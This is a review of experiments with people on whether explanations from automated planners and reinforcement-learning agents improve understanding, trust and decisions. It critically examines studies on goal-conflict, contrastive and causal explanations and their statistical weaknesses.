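# User studies of whether plan explanations improve human understanding and trust

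## What plan explanations are and how experiments test them

A plan explanation is information that a computer system gives a person about why it proposes a course of action, why it does not propose an alternative, or why no course of action will work. Most of these systems are automated planners, programs that compute sequences of actions for jobs such as routing delivery trucks or directing a robot. Others are agents that have learned by trial and error what to do in each situation. Designers hope explanations will help people understand the system better and rely on it when they should. Since the late 2010s, a small number of experiments with people have tested whether explanations do this.

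### Planners, plans and policies

Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and bring the children to a sports match in one afternoon. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) gave 131 people a larger version of this problem in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. Before a planner can help, someone has to describe the afternoon in a form that a program can search. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the usual form. It contains facts that can be true or false ("the parent is at home"), the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end (the goal), and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must all be true before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, cooking dinner requires groceries in the house, and driving to the store makes "the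 parent is at home" false and "the parent is at the store" true. All facts not listed in an action's effects stay the same. Each action also has a cost, such as the number of minutes it takes.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if carrying it out from the starting situation achieves the goal, and optimal if no other valid plan does better on a chosen measure, such as total time. "Drive to the store, buy groceries, drive home, cook dinner" is a valid plan for making dinner. With a detour past the library, it would still be valid but not optimal. A person can check that a plan is valid by going through it step by step. Checking that it is optimal is much harder because it requires ruling out every better plan, and this is where people are most likely to need help.

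A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, produces policies. A person can read a short plan from beginning to end, but usually sees only samples of a policy because it also covers situations that have not come up yet.

### The kinds of explanation

Suppose a planner sends a parent to a match by a long route. The parent thinks the route is wasteful because they believe a bridge is open, but the planner's map shows it closed. Telling the parent that the bridge is closed is enough to explain the route. Planning researchers call this model reconciliation. The system corrects the person's understanding of the situation until the plan is optimal under that understanding too. The person's understanding may differ from the planner's in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the route,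 so designers often look for the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested such corrections on people in a mock search-and-rescue task.

A person who has every fact right can still fail to work out what follows from them. The match and the cooking both fall in the evening, so the parent can do either but not both, while shopping fits with each. Cooking and the match form a minimal conflict, a set of goals that nobody can achieve together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time for cooking, the reply in Fouilhé and colleagues' example is "You'd need to cancel the sports match." That conflict is easy to spot without a computer, but the main task in their study had 19 goals and 224 minimal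 conflicts, which few people could find by inspection.

Other explanations answer the question "why this and not that?" *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) gives an example with two packages, two trucks and two drivers. The planner puts one package in each truck and finishes after 62 units of time. A user who would like to keep a truck in reserve asks why both packages cannot go in the same one. The system makes a plan that includes this choice and compares it with the original. One truck can deliver both packages, but it takes 104 units, so the user can weigh the spare truck against the delay. But when Borgo and colleagues required only that the user's chosen loading action appear somewhere in a new plan, the planner swapped the packages and still used both trucks, which did not answer the user's question.

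Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, hold that nearly every question of the form "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?", and that the unspoken Q determines what counts as an answer. In their example, Mr. Jones opened the window because he was hot. That doesn't help someone who wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, since being hot would explain either action.

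To explain policies, researchers often try to show what the agent values or what it attends to. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes both approaches. One method splits the agent's reward into parts that a person can recognise and shows how each action scores on each part. An agent choosing the family's route might display +5 for punctuality and −2 for fuel on the highway, and +1 and −1 on the back road (the numbers are invented). The other method produces a saliency map, a picture of the agent's input with the influential regions highlighted. Researchers make the map by altering small patches of the image and recording how much the agent's output changes. If the map highlights the traffic signal but not the billboard, the signal is driving the choice.

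### A short history of untested explanations

Explanation was already a research topic in the 1980s, when builders of expert systems (programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists) wanted them to justify their conclusions. Planning researchers adopted similar techniques, but according to Chakraborti and colleagues (2018), these mostly showed that a plan was correct and of good quality by the planner's own model of the world. That was more useful to specialists debugging the planner than to people affected by the plan. Interest revived after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, launched a programme on explainable AI. In 2017, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg complained that researchers were building explanations for themselves. They found 17 papers on the topic in a reading list compiled for a workshop in the field. Four had evaluations based on human behaviour,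 ten did not, and three offered no method to evaluate. Miller (2017) added in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most work relied on "the researchers' intuition" of what a good explanation is. Model reconciliation drew on psychology, but when Chakraborti and colleagues began their 2018 study, they knew of no earlier test of its algorithms on people.

Recent papers still complain that explainable AI research rarely tests explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted 128 papers with a human evaluation among 18,254. That 0.7 percent is almost certainly too low, because their search of titles and abstracts looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but could not match "user study". Stronger evidence from the same survey is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers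 that did use such phrases contained no human evaluation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find that researchers working on explanations of reinforcement learning agents routinely leave people out of their evaluations or ask only for their opinions.

### The parts of an experiment

Fouilhé and colleagues' study uses a typical experimental design. They randomly assigned 66 participants to a chat interface built on a large language model and 65 to an interface with a fixed menu of questions and template answers. With random assignment, only chance determines which group gets the more patient or more able people, so a large difference in results is hard to attribute to anything but the interface. This is a between-person design because each person used only one interface. The menu group is the control condition,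 against which the researchers measure the effect of the chat.

An experiment's control condition determines what it can show. Both groups in this study received explanations, so comparing them can show whether chat is a better way to deliver explanations, but not whether explanations help at all. For that question, the team relied on an earlier study.

In a within-person design, the same people see every version. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) describes a study that showed participants each of a robot's routes with seven explanations. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct, and they also picked favourites. Because each person's ratings are compared with their own, differences between people largely cancel out and the design needs fewer participants. The drawback is that an early explanation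 can affect how people judge a later one. People who see seven explanations of one route are also likely to compare them, which users of a working robot don't do.

Researchers often measure an explanation's effect with a rating scale, on which people mark how strongly they agree with a statement, typically from 1 to 5. Gyevnar and Towers prefer tests with right answers, such as asking people to predict the agent's next action and counting how often they succeed.

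Studies usually report an effect size and a p-value with each result. The effect size describes how big a difference is. A common version, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as big as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

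Effect size and p-value can lead to different conclusions. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) had eight students and junior researchers use a new questionnaire to rate good and deliberately bad explanations, of cruise control for instance. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, an effect size (d) of 1.5. Yet the team could report only p < 0.08, because eight raters give a test little statistical power, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect. The result therefore doesn't show that there was no difference. With many thousands of participants, a difference too small to matter can have a tiny p-value, which makes it easy to mistake for an important one.

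### Four claims that need separate evidence

The usual case for explanations moves quickly from explaining to trusting. Borgo and colleagues open with it: people must understand what an AI system is trying to achieve, and why, if they are to trust it. Miller calls this the field's "running hypothesis". Hoffman and colleagues, who also label it a hypothesis, put more steps in. In their account good explanations give users a good mental model, meaning their own picture of how the system works, and the mental model then produces appropriate trust and good performance. For plan explanations the case comes to four claims:

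1. People understand the explanation.
2. It improves their understanding of the task or of the system.
3. That understanding changes their trust in the right direction, upward where the system is reliable and downward where it is not.
4. They make better decisions as a result.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. The parent may understand "you'd need to cancel the sports match" but learn nothing about the other conflicts in a crowded afternoon. The parent may also learn how the planner works and still accept every plan without reading it. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, so researchers have to measure each outcome they draw conclusions about.

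People may not even understand an explanation. In a pilot for Fouilhé and colleagues' study, lay users often struggled to formulate questions, so they used the explanations less than the team had intended. Satisfaction does not prove that users are informed, either. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people may be satisfied with a misleading explanation if it fits what they want to hear.

Explanations can also improve people's performance without improving their opinions. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compares explanations that people could act on with placebic ones, which look like explanations but carry no useful information, and with no explanation. The actionable explanations raised people's scores, although some of the differences, including one against no explanation, were not statistically significant. People's ratings in the survey afterwards did not differ significantly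 between the groups, so a researcher who had run only the survey could have concluded that the explanations didn't help.

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where the system has earned it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted an AI more simply because it gave explanations, which they took as a general sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. That AI made predictions rather than plans, so the finding only suggests that explanations from planners might have the same effect. It is also unclear whether explanations come before trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) suggests that people may need to trust a system precisely because it is hard to explain, and Sreedharan and colleagues observe that we ask for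 fewer explanations from people we already trust.

The trust people report in a system can differ from how they act on its plans. Researchers usually measure trust as a stated willingness to rely on a system. Reliance is what people do with a plan, whether they accept, change or reject it. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) measures the two separately for some of its planners by asking people to rate their trust in a plan and to accept or reject it. Many studies do not measure reliance. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, find that earlier work does not clearly connect the information in an explanation to what users then do. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, reports an argument from Buçinca and colleagues that neither people's ratings nor their scores on tests of their mental model are good predictors of how much an explanation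 helps a person and an AI work together. They therefore argue for measuring the pair's performance directly.

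## Understanding the task: which goals can be achieved together

Understanding a planning task means knowing what the task allows, especially which goals cannot be achieved together. Researchers can test this by asking participants about combinations of goals that no explanation has mentioned, or by giving them a problem they can solve only with that knowledge. Understanding an explanation requires only grasping the sentence or picture shown, and researchers can test that with a few questions about it.

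### Following an explanation

*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people follow an explanation and whether pictures help. Participants planned a package delivery between two cities using trucks and airplanes, but the researchers had deliberately misdescribed the problem. They left out the rule that airplanes fly only between hubs for half of the participants, and gave the other half the wrong starting place for the package. Everyone first made a plan that would have worked under the false description. The system then explained the error, in text alone for some participants and in text with diagrams for the rest. This is model reconciliation, as with the closed bridge, but here the researchers knew exactly what the misunderstanding was because they had created it.

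Participants next answered seven questions about the explanation and were asked to repair their plans, without the button that had let them test a plan. Kumar and colleagues analysed 169 of their 200 participants, after dropping 30 who had failed to make a first plan and one who had failed the attention checks. The diagram group answered 5.40 of the seven questions correctly on average and the text group 4.76. The difference is significant (p = 0.02), although the published test refers to 193 people rather than 169. In the diagram group 69.8 percent repaired their plans, against 62.7 percent in the text group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

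Repairing the plan is the better test of task understanding, because the participant has to work out how the corrected fact affects a whole sequence of actions. Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but failed to repair the plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors. Another possible explanation is that these people understood the correction but couldn't apply it.

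The advantage of the diagrams came almost entirely from participants with a computer science background. Of these participants, 79.3 percent repaired their plans when shown diagrams and 58.5 percent when shown text (p = 0.12). Subtracting them from the totals leaves repair rates of about 65 percent with diagrams and 67 percent with text for everyone else, and the gap between diagrams and text on the seven questions also shrinks to about a quarter of a question. The study therefore gives little evidence that diagrams helped laypeople understand the delivery problem. It also can't show whether either version was better than no explanation, because every participant got one.

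### What people ask about plans

Kumar and colleagues gave participants an explanation regardless of whether they wanted one. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) studied what people want to know. They showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river under awkward rules about sailing the boat, trucks and airplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question that occurred to them. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions.

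The team classed 151 of the 168 (89.9 percent) as contrastive questions about the plan. That fits the view of Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, but the result depends heavily on how the team classified the questions. The most common question, with 75 instances, was why an action was in the plan at all, and the team counted it as contrastive by reading it as "rather than not being there". Participants had a particular other action in mind in only 35 questions. For the second and third animations, they were also told to ask only about the plan's decisions and actions. The first animation had no such restriction and still produced 65 "why" questions out of 67, so the preference for "why" is probably real, at least among people watching a plan unfold.

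People who have to solve the problem themselves seem to ask different questions from those in the animation study. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues had people work on planning problems without explanations and then asked which explanations they would have liked. Thirteen wanted the rules clarified, for instance whether they could leave a package somewhere for another truck to pick up. Seven wanted to know which goals conflicted. Only three asked about particular actions in the plan, the main topic in the animation study.

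Krarup and colleagues also built a tool that answers contrastive questions in the way Borgo and colleagues had proposed, by making a new plan that respects the user's suggestion. They tested it with 20 volunteers who imagined they were employees of a warehouse. Ten saw the original plan and the new one with the differences shown in colour and the costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the same two plans side by side without the highlighting. Because both groups saw the new plan, which is most of the explanation, the experiment tested only the highlighting.

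On a satisfaction questionnaire, the median answer was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The paper concludes that the tool helps users understand plans better, but the study didn't test their understanding. The p-value (about 0.0000001) is also too small for 20 people given the test statistic, apparently because the test treated every answer to every item as coming from a different person. The written comments are more informative. Participants liked the comparison but also wanted reasons. One wanted the logic behind each decision, and another wanted an argument for choosing one thing over anything else.

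In 2026 some of the same researchers studied how people give such reasons. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning problems, each with its best plan. They then added a restriction that made the plan worse or impossible, and asked the participants to explain why it did. In one problem a driver takes meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. With a refrigerated truck, the driver can visit the grocer first and drives for 25 minutes. With a small unrefrigerated truck, the driver has to take a bridge to reach the butcher first, before the meat spoils, and drives for 35 minutes.

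Someone who answers that the second route is longer has described the difference without giving its cause, which is that the meat spoils. To check whether a cited detail was a cause, the researchers deleted it from the problem, solved the problem again with and without the restriction, and looked at whether the difference had gone. If meat never spoils, both trucks can take the short route, so the spoiling rule counts as a cause.

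Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause. Together they cited 265 details that the team could test by deletion. Of these, 159 accounted for the whole difference on their own, 58 for part of it and 48 (18 percent) for none of it. Participants cited these irrelevant details even though they had the full description of the problem in front of them. In a problem about a satellite, for example, several participants blamed the time it takes to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite can do that while it is busy with something else. A system that imitates how people explain plans would therefore still need to compute the reasons it gives.

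### How goal-conflict explanations work

Researchers have tested the effect of goal-conflict explanations on task understanding more thoroughly than that of any other kind of plan explanation. Eifler et al. (2020) proposed this approach in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, answering "why doesn't the plan achieve this goal?" by computing which other goals a person would have to give up to achieve it.

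In the example of the parent's afternoon, the match and cooking dinner are the only two goals that can't be achieved together. Suppose each goal earns points when achieved, called its utility, with 3 for the match, 2 for cooking dinner and 1 for shopping.

| Goals | Possible? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Match, cooking, shopping | No | – |
| Match, cooking | No | – |
| Match, shopping | Yes | 4 |
| Cooking, shopping | Yes | 3 |
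| Match | Yes | 3 |
| Cooking | Yes | 2 |
| Shopping | Yes | 1 |

The best choice is the match plus shopping. The only minimal conflict is {match, cooking}. All three goals together are also impossible, but they don't form a minimal conflict, because the match and cooking still conflict when the parent drops shopping.

When someone asks why the plan leaves out a goal, the system finds the minimal conflicts that contain this goal and whose other goals the plan already achieves. It gives those other goals as the answer. If the plan includes the match and shopping and the parent asks about cooking, the conflict {match, cooking} qualifies, and the system answers that cooking would mean giving up the match. If the plan includes only the match and the parent asks about shopping, no conflict qualifies, and the system answers that shopping is possible as well. If the parent has insisted on goals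 that no plan can combine, the system lists the minimal conflicts among them.

The same information shows which goals to drop. A correction is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no unnecessary removals. It must include at least one goal from every minimal conflict. This example has two corrections, {match} and {cooking}. (An online version of Fouilhé and colleagues' paper, the source of this example, gives {cooking} and {match} as the conflict set, which is a misprint because the parent can achieve either goal alone.) If cooking also conflicted with shopping, the corrections would be {cooking} and {match, shopping}, and the parent would do better to drop cooking.

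Neither the planner nor the explanation system uses the points. The parent learns that cooking means missing the match and has to notice that this trades 3 points for 2. This is easy with three goals, and a simple rule such as "start with the most valuable goal and add whatever still fits" finds the best answer. The rule is risky for the afternoon that Fouilhé and colleagues gave their participants. Its 19 goals are worth 37 points in total, but a plan can achieve at most 27, and the best selection they report leaves out drinks with friends, one of the five goals worth 3 points. There are about 524,000 ways to choose among 19 goals, too many for a participant to try.

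Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built the first tool that let people ask such questions while they worked on a plan. Their example is a delivery problem with 11 goals and 10 minimal conflicts. A user asks why the blue truck doesn't visit the cafe, and the answer amounts to this: if it did, then either package 3 would stay undelivered or packages 2 and 3 would have to travel in different trucks. That is harder to read than the answer about the match. In the study by Eifler and colleagues that asked people which explanations they wanted, three users were unsure whether a conflict meant giving up one of the other goals or all of them. (Giving up one is enough to resolve a conflict.)

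These answers also don't explain why two goals conflict. The parent already knows that the evening is too short, but for a robot on Mars the reason might be the battery, the storage or the hours when a satellite is in range. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) extends the method to explain the conflict by looking for the smallest change that would remove it, such as one more unit of energy for the robot. The experiments with people tested only the original answers.

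### Better plans with questions than without

In 2022, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues reported the main test of goal-conflict explanations in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. They recruited crowd workers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, in place of professional planners. Each participant had up to 30 minutes to find the highest-scoring plan they could for a problem in which some goals were worth more points than others. Participants earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that grew with their score.

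Participants worked in rounds. They ticked the goals they insisted on, the planner looked for a plan that achieved those goals, and they saw the result and adjusted their selection. Half of them could also ask why the plan left out a goal, or why there was no plan. The others had the same tool without the questions, but they could still discover conflicts by trial and error, since two goals clash if the planner finds no plan when only those two are ticked. This makes the control condition strong, because explanations had to be more useful than trial and error to show a benefit.

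The team used three problems, with 100 runs of each, 50 per group. Parent's Afternoon was about driving a family to its activities. In Transport, two trucks with limited fuel delivered five packages. In Rovers, a Mars rover with limited energy and time collected data and sent it to a satellite. The table gives the size of each problem and the p-values Eifler and colleagues report for the difference between the groups' average best scores after 9, 18 and 30 minutes.

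| Problem | Goals | Minimal conflicts | p, 9 min | p, 18 min | p, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transport | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The explanation group had a higher average score than the control group at every point in all three problems. In Parent's Afternoon the difference was significant throughout. In Transport the two groups improved at a similar rate at first, but then the control group slowed down while the explanation group kept improving, and the difference was significant from about 15 minutes on. In Rovers the explanation group started faster but the control group caught up, and the difference was never significant. The paper shows the scores as curves and gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to tell how much the explanations helped.

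Eifler and colleagues suspect that Rovers was too complicated for people new to the tool. They point out that participants who had already done another problem scored better on Rovers than newcomers did, but this difference only shows that practice helps. Among experienced participants, those with explanations had no significant advantage over those without (p between 0.17 and 0.50 for the averages), though these groups were smaller, so the study may have missed a real benefit. Participants nevertheless rated the explanations about as helpful in Rovers as in the other problems.

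### The people who never asked

The experiment's most serious weakness is that it excluded participants from only one group. The team removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, which took out 25 percent of first-time users. This is understandable, since someone who ignores the explanations can't show what explanations do. But the control group also included people who would have ignored the question button if they had had one, and nobody could identify and remove them.

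Suppose, for example, that explanations have no effect. Three quarters of the participants are keen and score 80 percent of the maximum, while the remaining quarter are less keen, never ask anything and score 50 percent. The control group includes both kinds and averages 72.5 percent. The explanation group excludes the less keen participants and averages 80 percent, so the explanations appear to have raised scores by 7.5 percentage points.

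The earlier workshop paper by Eifler and colleagues describes the same design with 40 runs per problem. It reports that the team removed 11 of the 50 people in the explanation group, all for not asking questions, and 2 of the 36 in the control group, for not completing the study properly. Many participants also left soon after reaching 60 percent of the maximum, which earned them the first step of the bonus. Less motivated people would presumably leave early more often. If more of them remained in the control group, its average would flatten sooner, as it did in Transport in the larger study. The curve is equally consistent with the team's interpretation that explanations gave people insights they could use late in the task.

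The selection in Transport carried over to Parent's Afternoon. In the workshop version, the team removed nobody from either group in Parent's Afternoon itself, but 14 of the 20 people in its explanation group had come from Transport, where the filter had already removed those who didn't ask.

Assignment wasn't fully random in that version either. Once one group had its 20 people, the team sent all later arrivals to the other group. The filter removed more people from the explanation group, so that group would usually have filled up last and may have received most of the late arrivals.

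However, the same filter applied in Rovers and produced no lasting gap, so it doesn't always create large differences. A simple remedy, routine in medical research, is to compare everyone as originally assigned, including those who never used the treatment. This would probably understate the benefit for people who do ask questions, but the filter couldn't explain any advantage that remained. Until someone publishes that comparison, the gains in Parent's Afternoon and Transport are encouraging, but their size is unknown.

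Many people in the larger study took part more than once, so its three problems aren't independent experiments. The 300 runs came from at most 195 people. (The paper reports that about three quarters took part in two problems and half in all three, which can't be true of all 195, as they would then have produced well over 400 runs.) The team invited participants back to build up their experience with the tool, and kept each of them in the same group throughout. If the explanation group happened to contain more able people in the first problem, it had much the same people in the next. The order was also fixed, with Transport first and Rovers last, so the effect of a problem can't be separated from the effect of practice. Parent's Afternoon may have shown the clearest gain because family logistics are familiar, as the team suggests, or partly because most of its participants had used the tool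 before.

Even a clear difference in scores would be only indirect evidence of task understanding. Participants could ask questions until the end, so a person might have followed the answers one at a time and reached a high score without remembering any of the conflicts. The workshop study's questionnaire asked people how confident they were that they knew which goals could be achieved together, and the explanation group was only slightly more confident. A more direct test would remove the question button and ask participants which of several new goal combinations are possible. Kumar and colleagues did something close to this when they had participants repair their plans without the test button.

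### A chat in place of a menu

Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of delivering goal-conflict explanations, a chat and a menu. In the chat, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) translates the user's question into one of six standard forms, a separate algorithm computes the conflicts and corrections, and the language model puts the result into words. The model also suggests one to three questions at each step. The menu offers the same six kinds of question, but its answers only list the conflicts or corrections.

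Participants had 15 minutes, and their bonus again depended on their score. This time Fouilhé and colleagues applied the same filter to everyone, keeping only people who had used the explanations at least once. The chat group scored 20.8 out of 27 on average and the menu group 20.5. Ten of the 66 chat users found the best possible plan, as did nine of the 65 menu users. Both groups took about 14 minutes.

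The difference of 0.3 points isn't significant, and it is tiny next to the spread of scores, which was more than 4 points in each group. With groups of this size, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about two, so a large benefit from chat is unlikely, at least on this problem. Chat users did rate their explanations as significantly more helpful. They also tended to reach higher scores in fewer rounds, though not in less time, but this trend wasn't significant.

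Chat may have improved some things and worsened others. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate, so errors there could have offset the benefit of easier wording. The suggested questions, which made up 61.7 percent of those the chat users asked, may also have mattered more than the conversation. A third group using a menu with suggested questions would have been useful.

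A group without explanations would have been even more useful. The team relied instead on the 2022 study, which is missing the participants who asked no questions. The new afternoon was also much harder to plan than the old one, with 224 minimal conflicts instead of 25, and in the earlier study explanations made no significant difference on the problem with the most conflicts. It is therefore unclear whether either new group did better than people without explanations would have.

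### Why asking more questions goes with better scores

Within the chat group, people who asked more questions scored higher. The correlation was significant at 0.33 (p = 0.007), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the menu group, the correlation was slightly negative and not significant. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more from the chat when they engage with it. The earlier workshop study found correlations of about 0.3 in all three problems, none of them significant with 20 people each.

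Such a correlation can't show that the questions caused the higher scores, because participants chose how many to ask. A determined person asks more questions, but also tries more plans and thinks harder about each one, and would probably have scored well even with the button switched off. Fouilhé and colleagues partly allowed for this by counting questions per round, so that going through more rounds didn't in itself raise a person's count. The correlation fell to 0.25 but remained significant. Counting per round doesn't account for differences in ability or in how carefully people worked within a round.

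How well people are doing can also affect how much they ask. Someone who is doing well may stay interested and keep asking, while someone who is lost may give up. Or a person who finds the best plan early may stop asking, which would lower the correlation and hide a real benefit.

The two interfaces are also hard to compare because a count of questions doesn't measure the same thing in both groups. Menu users asked 22.8 questions on average and chat users 11.4, but one chat question could trigger many queries to the conflict algorithm, and the 11.4 questions amounted to 41.7 queries. To find out whether asking helps, researchers would have to randomly assign how many questions each person may ask, for example none, five or as many as they like, and then compare everyone's scores, including those of people who left their allowance unused.

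## Understanding the agent: predicting what it will do

To predict which goals the planner will choose, a person needs a mental model of what it aims for and how it decides, even if they already know every conflict in the parent's afternoon. Mental models matter even more with policies, which nobody can read from beginning to end. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver in a partly automated car, who has to anticipate when the car will fail and hand back control.

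### Three ways to test a mental model

The most common test is next-action prediction, in which participants see the agent in a situation and say what it will do next. The answers are easy to score, but a correct one may come from common sense. Anyone who has played Pac-Man will guess that an agent playing it runs from a nearby ghost, even if they know nothing about the agent. A group without explanations shows how often people can answer correctly using common sense, provided the situations aren't so easy that everyone is right.

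Another way to test understanding is to have people identify what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants had to rank the sources of reward in Pac-Man by how much each agent valued them. This tests understanding of the agent's reasons more directly than a single prediction does. But a person can know that an agent values ghosts over food pellets without knowing how much danger it will accept to catch a ghost, or how well it plays.

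Researchers also show people two agents and ask which is better. This resembles a decision that users face, but it is the easiest of these tests to pass without a mental model. Guessing is right half the time, and someone who sees one agent die early can choose the other without knowing how either one decides. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses a related test, in which people read or watch a summary and pick the matching agent from three short videos. One agent pursues its goal, one is short-sighted and one acts at random, and it takes little understanding to tell the random agent from the purposeful one.

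### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

The best-known prediction study is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020). Its agent had learned to play a simplified StarCraft II, a game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack an enemy base. The researchers drew a graph by hand that links the agent's actions to their effects. For example, building supply depots allows more units, and more units destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. During the agent's training, the system learned how strongly each quantity in the graph affects the next.

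The system explains an action by giving its immediate effect and the goal at the end of the chain, leaving out most of the steps between them. It answers a "why not" question by comparing the chain of the action taken with the chain of the alternative. If a participant asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the system answers that a supply depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

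Madumal and colleagues divided 120 crowd workers evenly into four groups. One group received these causal explanations and another a more detailed version of them. A third received "relevant variable" explanations, an older method that only names a quantity the action is likely to increase. The control group received no explanations. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing the game, and those with explanations could ask as many questions as they liked. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action after each. In four of these, a chain of causes from the first five clips applied again with different numbers. The other four test understanding better because participants had to combine chains and couldn't rely on memory alone. Participants did slightly worse on these.

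A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, close to the control group's average of 8.53. This makes the scores hard to interpret, so the team also calculated them with "I don't know" worth 0 points.

| Explanation | Average score | Average if "I don't know" earns 0 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
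|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 10.10 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 8.93 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 8.47 | 4.2 |

The averages hardly change, so participants almost never chose "I don't know". The last column is half of the one before it. Participants given causal explanations therefore made, on average, a little over one more correct prediction out of eight than those given no explanation. This difference is significant (p = 0.006), but the study is too small to estimate it precisely, and it could be anywhere from about a quarter of a prediction to two. Causal explanations also beat relevant variables (p = 0.034), which did no better than no explanation. The detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group, so the study doesn't show whether the extra detail helped or hurt.

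The control group's score of 4.2 out of 8 is hard to judge because the paper doesn't make clear how many actions people chose from. It mentions three options, but one of them may have been "I don't know". Guessing among three actions would give 2.7 correct predictions on average. Guessing between two would give 4, which would mean the control group learned almost nothing from watching.

A more serious problem is that the explanations also taught people the game. Knowing that supply depots lead to a bigger army, for example, would help anyone predict any sensible StarCraft player. Participants rated their experience with the game at 2 out of 5 on average, so many had something to learn. The higher scores may therefore reflect a better understanding of the game as much as a better mental model of this agent. A fifth group that received a short lesson on the game, but no explanation of the agent,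 could have separated the two effects.

The participants barely noticed their own improvement. On a five-point scale, the causal group rated its understanding 0.33 points higher than the control group did, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.50). Trust ratings did not differ significantly either, even on whether the agent was predictable. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust takes more interaction to develop, or that it had no reason to rise because their agent was not a trustworthy player.

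### Explaining what an action makes possible

Before a follow-up experiment, researchers asked 30 people to explain the StarCraft agent's behaviour in their own words. Many mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds this later action to the causal explanation. For instance, the agent trains a marine because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units and because training marines enables an attack.

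The experiment had 90 participants and three scenarios: fighting an enemy, rescuing a missing unit, and working with the agent to build a series of structures. Participants saw all three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each, and made four predictions per scenario. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Causal with later action |
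|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 38 | 50 or 53 (the paper gives both) | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Building together | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Explanations that included the later action did better than no explanation in all three scenarios. Plain causal explanations did so only in the fighting scenario, and only in a statistical test that treats a person's four answers as if they came from four people. In a test that compared people instead of answers, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). The results are in the same direction as those of Madumal and colleagues, but they suggest the benefit of plain causal explanations is smaller and less certain.

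The increase from 50 to 81 percent in the building scenario should be interpreted differently, because participants were the agent's partners and were asked what they themselves would do next. The structures have to be built in a certain order, and an explanation that names the action made possible by the current one reveals part of that order. Participants may have learned this order without learning much about the agent. The new explanations also included numerical thresholds, such as the 18 units, so naming the later action may not account for the whole increase.

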